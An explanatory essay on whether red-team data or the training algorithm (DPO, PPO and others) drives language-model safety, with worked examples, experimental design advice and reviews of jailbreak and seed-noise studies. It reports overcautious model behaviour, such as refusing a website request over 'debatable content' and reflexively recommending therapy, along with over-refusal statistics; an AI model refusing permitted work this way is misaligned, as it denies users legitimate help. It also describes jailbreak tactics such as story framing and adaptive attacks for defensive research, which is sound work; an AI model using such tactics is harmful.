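# Whether Red-Team Data or the Training Algorithm Determines How Safely a Language Model Behaves

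## What safety training consists of

Safety training trains a language model to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A chat model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Its developers then shape how it answers people, mostly with examples of good answers and human judgements about which of two answers is better. Much of this material deals with everyday requests. The rest is red-team data, which consists of prompts that people or programs wrote to make a model misbehave, along with the answers or labels that developers attach to them for training.

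Two chat models can both go through this process and behave very differently. Suppose that both refuse a plain request for bomb-making instructions. When someone wraps the request in a jailbreak, such as a story in which a retired chemist recites the steps to his grandson, one model still refuses almost every time, while the other complies in a third of the attempts. The developer of the more robust model may have collected many more kinds of red-team prompts, or prompts closer to the ways in which that particular model fails. Or the two developers may have had much the same prompts, but one trained with reinforcement learning while the other applied a simpler rule to a fixed file of examples. Two developers usually differ on all of these points at once, so defining what it would mean to change only one takes some care.

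### From pretraining to a reward model

The usual sequence of stages goes back to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT. The researchers trained GPT-3 on demonstrations of good answers, collected human comparisons of the model's outputs, and used those comparisons as a reward signal.

Safety training comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in text that people wrote for all sorts of purposes. A model trained on chemistry textbooks and crime novels can continue a question about poisons with instructions for making one or with a rebuke, and the training objective does not favour the rebuke.

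In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers pair prompts with the answers they want, and each update raises the probability of the given answer. For safety, they pair harmful prompts with refusals. SFT doesn't need examples of bad answers, because the model trains only on text it should imitate.

Bad answers first enter the training data with preference pairs. The SFT model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a labeller picks the better one according to the question they are given. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses, and the other begins to give advice about planning and patience. The labeller should prefer the advice if asked which answer is more helpful, but the refusal if asked which is more harmless.

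From a large set of such choices the developers train a reward model, which gives any answer to any prompt a single score. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer the labeller preferred, $y_l$ the one they rejected, and $r$ the score. If two answers have equal scores, labellers should pick each one 50% of the time. With a gap of 1, they should pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding the same number to every score for a given prompt doesn't change them.

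### The objective, and two ways to reach it

In the last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model trains towards answers that score well, without drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard objective, which amounts to this:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y)\ -\ \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\ \Big]$$

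The model in training is $\pi$, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $D$ is the set of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting point, normally the SFT model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the new model's own answers, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Without the penalty, the model could produce odd text that the reward model overrates, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

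Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the standard algorithm for this objective. The model samples an answer and the reward model scores it. PPO subtracts the drift penalty from the score and updates the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then samples another answer.

The objective has an exact solution, at least on paper:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

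Each answer's probability is its reference probability times the exponential of its reward over $\beta$, divided by $Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ is the sum of that product over all possible answers, so the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a jailbreak prompt has only two possible answers. The reference model complies 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the refusal 2 points higher. With the same preference data, the optimal model refuses about 45% of the time when $\beta = 1$, about 86% when $\beta = 0.5$, and practically always when $\beta = 0.1$. But if the reward model scored the two answers equally, perhaps because the red-team data contained nothing like this jailbreak, the refusal rate would stay at 10% for any value of $\beta$. Red-team data affect the result through $r$, earlier training affects it through $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ controls how far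 the reward can override the reference model's behavior.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because the sum runs over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around it. Take the solution above and solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model only looks at the gap between two answers, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO):

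$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The subscript $\theta$ stands for the weights being trained, and the average is over a fixed set of preference pairs. Each fraction divides an answer's probability under the model being trained by its probability under the reference model. Minimising the loss pushes the preferred answer's probability up, relative to the reference model, and the rejected answer's down. The more wrongly the model ranks a pair, the more that pair influences the update. All pairs have equal influence at the start, when the model is identical to its reference, and a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has almost none.

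So PPO and DPO aim at the same optimum, though either may fall short of it. They differ in that PPO repeatedly samples new answers from the model during training, while DPO never does. A related method, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), drops the reference model and adds a preference term to the SFT loss, combining imitation and preference training in one stage.

### What can vary separately

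*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides preference training into four parts: the preference data, the learning algorithm, the reward model, and the prompts that PPO uses when it samples answers. A slightly finer division is useful for safety, because "preference data" covers several things that a developer can change separately.

1. The prompts: which harms and attack tactics they include, and how many harmless requests sit beside them.
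2. The answers attached to them, which may be curt refusals, explanations, or partial help, and which may come from people or from some other model.
3. The feedback, meaning what the training signal says about an answer. It can be an answer to imitate, a score from a rule or a reward model, or a preference, which may come from a person or, as in *Constitutional AI* (2022), from an AI system.
4. The loss, including its regularisation: plain imitation, DPO, the value of $\beta$.
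5. The source of the answers that the model trains on. They can come from a file that someone collected beforehand, or fresh from the model in training (on-policy data).

A developer could change only the data by keeping the same jailbreak prompts and still training with DPO, but replacing the curt refusals with explained ones. Replacing the DPO loss with ORPO on the same preference pairs would change only the algorithm.

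Replacing DPO with PPO also changes which answers the model trains on. Ivison and colleagues gave the two algorithms the same preference datasets, but the PPO models trained on answers they wrote during training, which were in no dataset. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) treat the source of the answers as a separate design choice, alongside the preference model and the regularisation. That seems sensible, because the source can change while the loss stays the same. Iterative DPO, which the survey also covers, keeps the DPO loss but trains the model on its own recent output. The current model writes new pairs of answers, a person or an automated system labels them, DPO runs on the result, and the cycle repeats.

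Red-team prompts are also hard to classify as either data or part of the algorithm. An automated attacker is a language model that writes these prompts, and some attackers keep rewriting a prompt until the target model complies. The resulting prompts are data, but they are also part of a procedure, because a different target would have led the attacker to write different ones. A developer who keeps the prompts fixed and changes the target is no longer following that procedure. If the trained model is safer, one person can credit the algorithm that generated the prompts and another can credit the prompts themselves, even though the two may agree about everything that happened.

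### Attack success and over-refusal

The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial harmful prompts that a model answers harmfully. A lower rate indicates a safer model, but the rate alone is easy to game. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) notes that a model that refuses every prompt has an attack success rate of zero.

Researchers therefore also measure the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses. Definitions differ slightly, and *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) counts partial refusals too. This rate is just as misleading on its own, because a model with no safety training that answers everything would get a perfect score.

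A model's over-refusal rate does not seem to predict how often it complies with harmful requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, found over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70% and almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.032). A sample of 21 models could easily miss a modest correlation in either direction, but not a strong one. In one over-refusal, Llama-3-8B declined to help build a website because the site would feature "debatable content". In a comparison of training methods, a drop in attack success therefore proves little without the over-refusal rate. A method that cuts attack success from 20% to 5% but raises over-refusal from 3% to 40% may have done little more than make the model refuse more requests of every kind.

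Another weakness of attack success as a measure is that it depends on how success is judged. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight common automatic judges on 1,040 responses from two models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, under the same attack. The success rates for these same responses ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The HarmBench classifier made Llama-2 look more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9%), although that gap did not survive correction for multiple tests. OpenAI's moderation tool made Llama-3 look more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%), largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. A single human annotator found little difference between the models (4.2% against 5.0%), but the paper does not treat those labels as ground truth.

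The number of tries also affects the reported success rate. If an attack works 5% of the time and a tester counts a prompt as broken when any of 20 independent tries succeeds, the reported rate is about 64%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which system is safer are based on comparing unlike quantities. A gap of a few percentage points between two training methods is therefore meaningful only when both are tested with the same prompts, judge and number of tries.

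### Anthropic's experiments of 2022

InstructGPT's training did not aim at harmlessness. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make that point in describing what they did differently at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They hired crowdworkers to chat with a model of 52 billion parameters and gave them one of two jobs. In the helpfulness job, a worker asked for assistance and at each turn picked the more helpful of two answers. In the red-teaming job, a worker tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful answer. The core dataset came to 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-team comparisons. (A later collection, with models that the team retrained roughly every week, added only helpfulness data.)

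Bai and colleagues trained reward models on these comparisons and then ran PPO. They used a drift penalty with a coefficient of only 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without it. Even here, a language model wrote most of the PPO prompts, generating 369,000 from a handful of examples. The other 137,000 came from the comparison data.

Models trained on the helpfulness comparisons alone were far easier to red-team than models trained on both kinds. The training method was the same and the data differed, so this is early evidence for the data explanation. It is a fairly weak test, because hardly anyone would expect a model to resist attacks if its training never penalised giving in to them.

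The red-team data also made many of the models overcautious. At one stage they gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to how they had collected the data. Workers always chose the worse answer, so the conversations got steadily worse, and the comparisons showed plenty about what to avoid but very little about what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. A flat refusal was enough to score well on red-team prompts, and it was much easier to learn than being helpful. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in the PPO stage partly corrected the over-refusal without a change of algorithm.

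The companion paper, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), compared methods rather than data. The same pool of people attacked four kinds of model, each in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters). Earlier studies had also used crowdworkers to attack dialogue agents, but with smaller models and fewer attacks.

The plain model had a single example conversation in its prompt, just enough to make it behave like a chatbot. The prompted model had fourteen examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. For the rejection-sampling model, the team drew sixteen answers from the prompted model at each turn, ranked them with a reward model, and showed the attacker the two least harmful. For the RLHF model, the team used reinforcement learning to train the prompted model to score higher on the same reward model. They had trained that reward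 model to judge harmlessness using red-team attacks on the 52-billion-parameter prompted model.

Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers. The interface assigned workers to models at random and did not reveal which model they had. After each conversation the attacker rated their own success from 0 to 4. As a second measure, the researchers had the reward model score every reply and kept the worst score in each conversation.

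The fourteen example conversations made no discernible difference to the attackers' own ratings. By those ratings, rejection sampling made the model the hardest to attack at every size, and none of the four kinds of model showed a clear trend with size. The results differ partly under the reward model's scores, where RLHF models become harder to attack as they grow and match rejection sampling at 52 billion parameters, while the other three kinds stay flat.

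Rejection sampling and RLHF share a starting point and a reward model, and therefore the same red-team comparisons. Rejection sampling filters answers when the model is used and leaves its weights unchanged, while RLHF changes the weights. Because the red-team data are the same, the difference between the two in the attackers' ratings is an effect of the method. The much larger difference between the prompted model and either of these two is harder to attribute, because the red-team data and a method for using them are introduced together.

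The result for size deserves some suspicion because it rests on scores from the same reward model that RLHF trains the language model to please. Ganguli and colleagues expect RLHF models to do well on these scores by design. The attackers' ratings avoid this problem and show no such trend, but when three reviewers reread a sample of 1,000 conversations, their agreement with each other and with the original attacker was low (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The reward model's red-team data also came from attacks on a 52-billion-parameter model, and Bai and colleagues remark that answers from much smaller models tend to fall outside the data such a reward model was trained on. Some of RLHF's apparent improvement with size could therefore come from red-team data that fits the big model better.

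The released dataset also contains no "roleplay attacks", the team's term for asking a model to play a malevolent character, although the team found informally that the RLHF model would do so. The rejection-sampling models did best in the comparison, but the researchers' reading of the transcripts was that these models tended to be harmless by being evasive. Because every conversation in the experiment was an attack, the researchers could not measure how often the models would refuse ordinary users' harmless requests.

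## How an experiment can separate data from algorithm

In Anthropic's 2022 experiments, Bai and colleagues changed the data and Ganguli and colleagues changed the method. Comparing their results can't reliably show which change did more, because the two teams tested different models in different ways. Neither team could find out whether a better algorithm helps more when the data are also better.

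A factorial design separates the effect of the data from the effect of the algorithm. Researchers train models with every combination of the data sets and algorithms they want to compare. Two data sets and two algorithms make four combinations, called cells. In each cell, the researchers train several models that differ only in their seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Without those repeats, nobody could tell whether a difference between two cells came from the data or algorithm, or only from random variation between runs.

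### An invented example

Suppose that a team has a narrow set of red-team data, which covers only a few kinds of harm and attack tactic, and a broad one. The team trains the same starting model on each set with DPO and with PPO, using three seeds per cell, and gets the average attack success rates below. (I.e. twelve models in all. The numbers are made up.)

| | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow data | 40% | 34% |
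| Broad data | 18% | 8% |

Going from narrow to broad data lowers attack success by 22 points under DPO and 26 under PPO, so the data effect is the average, 24 points. Going from DPO to PPO lowers it by 6 points on the narrow data and 10 on the broad data, so the algorithm effect is 8 points. The interaction is 4 points, which is how much more the switch to PPO lowers attack success on the broad data than on the narrow data.

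Twelve models are enough to establish the first two effects but not the third. Suppose that models in the same cell vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. The average of three models then has a standard error of $3/\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7. Write $\bar y$ for a cell's average, with N or B for the data and D or P for the algorithm:

$$\text{data effect} = \frac{(\bar y_{ND}-\bar y_{BD})+(\bar y_{NP}-\bar y_{BP})}{2}$$

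$$\text{interaction} = (\bar y_{NP}-\bar y_{BP})-(\bar y_{ND}-\bar y_{BD})$$

Both formulas use all four cells, whose independent standard errors of 1.7 points combine to about 3.5. Calculating the data effect or the algorithm effect involves dividing by two, which reduces the standard error to about 1.7. Calculating the interaction does not, so its standard error stays at about 3.5. The data effect is therefore about 14 standard errors from zero, the algorithm effect between 4 and 5, and the interaction only a little over 1. A true interaction between −3 and 11 points would fit these results. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 4 points, the team would need about 18 seeds per cell, or 72 models.

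Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale. PPO removes 15% of the successful attacks on the narrow data (40 to 34) but 56% on the broad data (18 to 8). If the team compared ratios instead of points, the interaction estimated from the same twelve models would be about 2.6 standard errors from zero, which passes the significance threshold most journals use. Points are the natural scale for counting harmful answers, and ratios are the natural scale for measuring how many more attempts an attacker needs.

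Only two cells determine whether the data or the algorithm has the larger effect. Subtracting the algorithm effect from the data effect leaves the result for narrow data with PPO minus the result for broad data with DPO, which is 34 − 18 = 16 points. A developer who can make only one improvement is choosing between these two cells, and here should improve the data.

Now replace the narrow set with a better one, on which DPO gets 22% and PPO gets 14%. The data effect falls to 5 points and the algorithm effect rises to 9. The algorithm now comes out ahead, although DPO, PPO and the broad data are all the same as before. (Three seeds per cell wouldn't be enough to establish the new ranking, because the two cells that decide it are 4 points apart with a standard error of 2.4.)

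Whether data or the algorithm matters more depends on how much the data sets and the algorithms being compared differ, so "data matter more than the algorithm" can't be a general fact about language models. Comparing a careless data set with a careful one will make data look decisive, while algorithms will look irrelevant if the only alternative to DPO is a version of it with one altered term. The sensible comparison is probably among the data sets and algorithms that a developer would really choose from, but people can reasonably disagree about which those are.

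### Two designs that come close

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system with a step that looks a lot like a factorial experiment. The system attacks the current model with three red-teaming methods and keeps the attacks that succeed. It then pairs each source of attacks with each of three training methods in short pilot runs. Every pilot starts from the same model, uses the same number of attacks from its source, and is tested on the same held-out validation prompts. The system ranks the combinations by how much attack success falls and uses the promising ones for full training.

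This is a search for a good recipe, so it only has to find the best combinations of data and algorithm, not estimate the average effect of either. The three training methods also change the data. A3 pairs each harmful request with a harmless request that looks similar and fine-tunes on both. SInternal fine-tunes the model to write safety critiques of its own answers, using an expert's critiques as examples. AlphaAlign uses reinforcement learning with a reward for safe answers. If A3 beat SInternal on every source of attacks, the harmless lookalikes might be the reason, since both methods use supervised fine-tuning.

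*SafeEvo* (2026) illustrates a more common problem. It trains models with SFT on refusals from one public data set and with DPO on preference pairs from another. Because it doesn't test either loss on the data used for the other, any difference between the SFT and DPO results could come from the loss or from the data. This doesn't affect the paper's own question, which is how different ways of updating a model's parameters compare under each loss.

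### How much chance contributes

The invented example assumed that the seed moves attack success by about 3 points. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of the real figure. The experiment started from DataDecide, a public collection of base models that includes 1-billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 different bodies of text, called data recipes, with three seeds per recipe. "Data" in this experiment means pretraining text, not red-team data.

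Chang and colleagues gave each of these 75 base models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which made 150 models. The training was SFT followed by DPO, using a public recipe called Tülu 3. They then sampled 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and an automatic judge marked each answer as a refusal or not. They define a model's vulnerability on a prompt as the share of its answers that aren't refusals. This is a looser measure than attack success, because an answer can be harmless without being a refusal.

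To test whether the same prompts break any two models, the researchers computed the correlation between the models across prompts and corrected it for the noise of having only 20 answers per prompt. Two models from the same pretraining run, with safety training in a different order, correlated at 0.984 on average. The correlation fell to 0.811 for models from different pretraining runs on the same text, and to 0.779 when the text differed as well. Most of the drop therefore comes with a new pretraining run, even when the text stays the same.

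Fixing the pretraining seed hardly helps. The team pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed, with the same starting weights and the same order of text, and the new models correlated at 0.844 with the original and with each other. GPUs don't carry out the same calculation in exactly the same way each time, and over a whole pretraining run these tiny differences appear to be enough to give each model its own weak points.

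The pretraining text had more influence on how often a model breaks than on which prompts break it. It accounted for 49% of the variance between models in average vulnerability (95% interval 12% to 70%), compared with 32% (16% to 59%) for the pretraining run and 19% (11% to 37%) for the order of examples in safety training. The intervals are too wide to be sure of this ranking, which also changes with the judge. Under a second judge, Qwen3Guard, the text accounted for only 23%, the run for 49% and the order of examples for 28%.

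These shares also have the weakness of the invented example. The 49% applies to these 25 bodies of text, and a more similar set of 25 would have produced a smaller share. The standard deviations, in percentage points, are easier to apply elsewhere. They were 3.5 for the text, 2.7 for the pretraining run and 2.1 for the order of the safety examples. On these figures, if someone gives one base model two kinds of safety training, with one run of each, a different order of examples could produce a gap of up to about 6 points. If the two runs also start from different base models, the gap could reach about 9 or 10 points. Many published differences between training methods are no larger than this gap.

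Comparisons through a single model are therefore wrong fairly often. When Chang and colleagues compared two bodies of text through one model each, 23.4% of the comparisons ranked them in the opposite order from the averages over six models. Even when those averages were at least 2 points apart, 14.8% of the comparisons reversed the order. Adding pretraining seeds helps most. With four safety-training runs on one base model, the average for a body of text had a standard error of 2.93 points. With one run on each of two base models, the standard error was 2.43 points, and with three base models it was 1.99.

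If a safety-training experiment starts every combination of data and algorithm from the same base model, that model's peculiarities affect all the results and partly cancel out when the results are compared. The effect may still be specific to that model, and only repeating the experiment on a second base model can rule this out.

All of this comes from small models and one family of pretraining runs. *DACE* (2026), a method that trains an attacker and a defender against each other, provides a little evidence on seed noise in larger models. It repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three seeds and compared the results with three runs of a rival method, MAGIC. The main differences in safety were ten to a hundred times larger than the spread between seeds, but the ranking of the two methods on harmless requests was noise. Three seeds can therefore be enough to show a large effect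 clearly, although most of the other results in *DACE* rest on single runs.

### Changing the safety data and nothing else

In one test, Chang and colleagues replaced all 110,800 safety examples in Tülu 3's SFT stage, which has 866,138 examples in total. They used the same number of examples from other public safety sets and kept the number of refusals of harmful prompts the same (52,123). They did not change the remaining SFT examples or the DPO stage.

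The researchers preregistered a prediction that two models from the same pretraining run, trained on different safety data, would break on more similar prompts than two models from different runs trained on the same safety data. This required a correlation above 0.811 for the same-run pair, but the result was 0.558. Changing the safety data had a larger effect on which prompts broke a model than changing the pretraining run did, so the researchers limited their main claim to models with the same safety training.

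Nearly all of this change was on one kind of test prompt. On prompts from WildJailbreak, a public set of jailbreaks, the correlation was 0.390 between the two sets of safety data and 0.854 between different pretraining runs that used Tülu 3's data. On HarmBench's human-written jailbreaks, the corresponding correlations were 0.821 and 0.773. The likely reason is that Tülu 3's safety data include WildJailbreak's training prompts and the replacement data do not. A researcher who tested only on WildJailbreak would have concluded that safety data matter far more than the pretraining run, and one who tested only on HarmBench, that the run matters slightly more.

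With the replacement data, the models' average vulnerability also fell from 49% to 25%, although the researchers had expected it to rise. Models pretrained on two other bodies of text had smaller drops, from 52% to 36% and from 52% to 38%. At face value, changing the data while holding the algorithm fixed reduced vulnerability by 24 points in the first set of models, far more than the variation between seeds.

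The true effect may be much smaller, because the judge often missed refusals. Human labellers confirmed about 76% of the answers that the judge had marked as non-refusals with the replacement data. With Tülu 3's data, they confirmed 53% across all 25 bodies of text, and 75% for the one used in this test, though that figure is based on only ten answers. The gap is about 18 points if the 75% figure is right and about 7 if the 53% figure is right. The two datasets also differ in more than their attacks, since Tülu 3's includes 10,087 refusals of harmless prompts and the replacement has none. The test used only one replacement set and one algorithm, so it doesn't show whether PPO would have gained as much from the change.

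### A comparison of algorithms, on mathematics

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) similarly compared algorithms, using about 240 training runs in one codebase. The task was mathematics, so the results aren't evidence about safety, but they show how comparisons of algorithms can mislead when the data stay fixed.

In one part of the experiment, Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with DPO and 19 alternative preference losses, using five seeds for each. The models trained with DPO solved 49.8% of a set of grade-school problems. Those trained with ORPO, the best alternative, solved 53.9%, a lead that would arise by chance about 1.3% of the time. Because testing 19 alternatives makes some lucky results likely, the significance threshold was corrected to 0.26%. No alternative was significantly better than DPO by that standard, and only SimPO was significantly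 worse, by 11.5 points.

Li concludes that the choice of loss function makes a difference of about 1 point, which implies that developers should work on something else. That may be right, but the experiment can't support so small an estimate. The paper puts its chance of detecting a 1-point difference at 80%, which is hard to believe when a 4.1-point lead failed the significance test. For 12 of the 20 loss functions, all five seeds ended with identical training losses, which casts doubt on how independent those runs were. Large gains over DPO seem unlikely in this setting, but moderate ones remain possible.

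The ranking of algorithms also changed with model size. At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT solved 54.4% of the problems, DPO 49.1% and SimPO 38.7%. The order was the same at 3 billion but reversed at 7 billion, where SimPO solved 85.8%, DPO 83.9% and SFT 76.4%. The 7-billion runs trained only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA), but using LoRA at 3 billion made little difference, so Li attributes the reversal to size.

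The main score counted an answer as correct only if the model wrote it in the expected format. Under more lenient scoring, SFT at 7 billion parameters gains 3.9 points and SimPO loses 4.9, which puts them at roughly 80% and 81%. Nearly all of SimPO's lead over SFT therefore came from formatting. Jailbreak judges can produce similarly misleading differences.

The paper's most useful warning may be about a bug. PyTorch's DistributedSampler, a standard component that shuffles training examples, uses its own seed, which is 0 unless someone sets it. Li's code never passed its seed to the sampler, so runs with supposedly different seeds saw the same examples in the same order, and DPO at 1.5 billion parameters scored exactly 51.18% three times. Someone who saw only the summary would have taken this for a very precise measurement. After the fix, two DPO runs at 3 billion parameters scored 16.45%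 and 12.43%.

### What a fair test has to control

Every algorithm should use the same prompts and preference judgements. For PPO, that means training the reward model on the same pairs that DPO trains on directly. The answers can't be the same, because PPO generates new ones during training, but a team can add iterative DPO as a third arm to separate the effect of fresh answers from the effect of the loss.

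Algorithms given the same prompts can use different amounts of compute. In Li's experiment at 1.5 billion parameters, the best reinforcement-learning method took about six times as long as SFT. If compute is fixed instead, the faster algorithm can use the remaining compute for more data or tuning, and the comparison is no longer between algorithms on the same data. I don't think either choice is neutral, so the best a team can do is report both comparisons. Each cell should also get the same number of attempts at tuning the learning rate and $\beta$. Li used the published default settings for all 20 losses, which is a reasonable shortcut but favours any loss whose defaults suit the task.

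The test needs held-out attacks, meaning types that appear in none of the training sets. The WildJailbreak result above shows how much this matters. If the test uses a tactic that only the broad data include, part of the measured data effect comes from familiarity with that tactic. Prompts from the training distribution are still worth including, but their results belong in a separate column.

The experiment also needs adaptive attacks, which are developed against the model being tested. A fixed list of jailbreaks usually comes from attacks on an earlier model, and a list that is hard for one model to resist can be easy for a very similar one. Chang and colleagues found that the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates remained the most effective in 67% of pairs when only the order of safety training changed, but in only 27% when the pretraining run changed. *Curriculum Learning for Safety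 Alignment* (2026) offers a practical example of adaptive testing. It trains three DPO models with different seeds for each method and optimises three of its attacks afresh against every target. Its reported spread includes variation between training runs but not between attack runs, because each attack runs only once per model.

Every combination of data and algorithm must be tested with the same kind of attack and the same attack budget. Chouldechova and colleagues liken testing under unequal conditions to a clinical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. Enrolling more patients would make both estimates more precise but would not improve the comparison.

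Small details of the setup also need to match. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran one automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under several reasonable setups. Its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on chat formatting, the model's numerical precision and the characters the attack could use. Without a system message, it fell to 47%. The range among the reasonable setups is larger than the algorithm's effect in the invented example.

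Each cell needs several seeds for the reasons above, and experimenters should check that different seeds produce different models. Adding seeds doesn't remove the noise from a small set of test prompts. As Beyer and colleagues point out, if 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 42% to 58%, and common test sets have only 100 to 500 prompts. Using the same prompts in every cell helps, because a prompt that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the others, so some of the noise cancels when cells are compared.

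Finally, the cells should match on over-refusal. This can be done by training each cell at several values of $\beta$, plotting attack success against over-refusal, and comparing the curves at the same over-refusal rate. Adding harmless prompts to the training data until the rates agree would change the data, which the experiment is meant to hold fixed. The comparison also needs several seeds, because two cells that seem to match after one run each may be several points apart. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, a single model's refusal rate on harmless prompts had a standard error of 4.5 points as an estimate for its pretraining text, compared with 3.4 on jailbreaks, and the pretraining run accounted for 72% of the variance.

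## What the algorithm changes when the data are the same

PPO and DPO can produce models that differ greatly in safety when trained on the same preference pairs, even though the two algorithms have the same optimum in theory. In one experiment with Llama 2, 99.5% of the PPO model's answers on a safety test were safe, compared with 55.4% of the DPO model's. Much of the difference comes from answers that the preference pairs don't contain.

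### Answers that the pairs leave out

Take a jailbreak that asks for a bomb recipe in the form of a grandfather's story, and suppose that a model has only three possible answers. It can refuse, tell the story with the recipe in it, or skip the story and list the steps. The preference data contain a single comparison, in which a labeller preferred the refusal to the story. Nobody ever compared the list with anything. Here are the reference model and two models that would fit this comparison equally well:

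| | Refusal | Story (in the pair) | List (not in the pair) | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The DPO loss depends only on how far training has raised the refusal's probability relative to the story's. In the reference model that ratio is 0.20/0.50, or 0.4. In models A and B it is 20, which is fifty times higher, so they have exactly the same loss:

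$$-\log\sigma(\beta\log 50)\approx 0.517 \qquad (\beta = 0.1)$$

The loss was 0.693 at the start of training, so both models have reduced it by the same amount. But model A gives a harmful answer 40% of the time, while model B does so 80% of the time, no better than the reference model. Model B now rarely produces the story and usually produces the list instead.

DPO does not necessarily produce model B. If each answer had its own adjustable score, gradient descent would raise the refusal's score, lower the story's and leave the list's unchanged. By the time the ratio reached 20, the model would refuse 79% of the time. But a language model produces all its answers from the same weights. An update that makes the story less likely may make the list less likely too, since both contain the recipe. It may instead make the list more likely, if the model mainly learns to stop telling stories, and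 the loss would be the same in both cases.

PPO first trains a reward model on the same comparison. The list isn't in the reward model's training data either, but the reward model scores the list whenever the language model writes it, which at first happens in 30% of samples. If the score is low, the update makes the list less likely, and the next batch contains fewer such lists. DPO has no step that could make this correction.

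How well the correction works depends on the reward model. Suppose it scores the refusal $3.9\beta$ above the story, the gap that corresponds to a fifty-fold change in the ratio. The optimal model then refuses 93% of the time if the reward model scores the list as low as the story, but only 39% if it scores the list as high as the refusal. If it scores the list about $\beta$ higher than the refusal, the optimum is model B, the same bad result that DPO allows.

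PPO also can't correct an answer it never samples. If the reference model wrote the list once in 10,000 tries, a training run that samples each prompt a few dozen times would probably never come across it. This matters little for ordinary use, but an attacker can rephrase the prompt until the list becomes likely. The prompts used for PPO, which are part of the training data, therefore need to include the kinds of jailbreak that attackers use.

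A developer could instead keep DPO and add a second comparison, in which the refusal is preferred to the list. If training then raised the refusal's probability fifty-fold relative to each harmful answer, the model would again refuse 93% of the time. In this example, one more labelled pair has the same effect as a reward model that generalises well.

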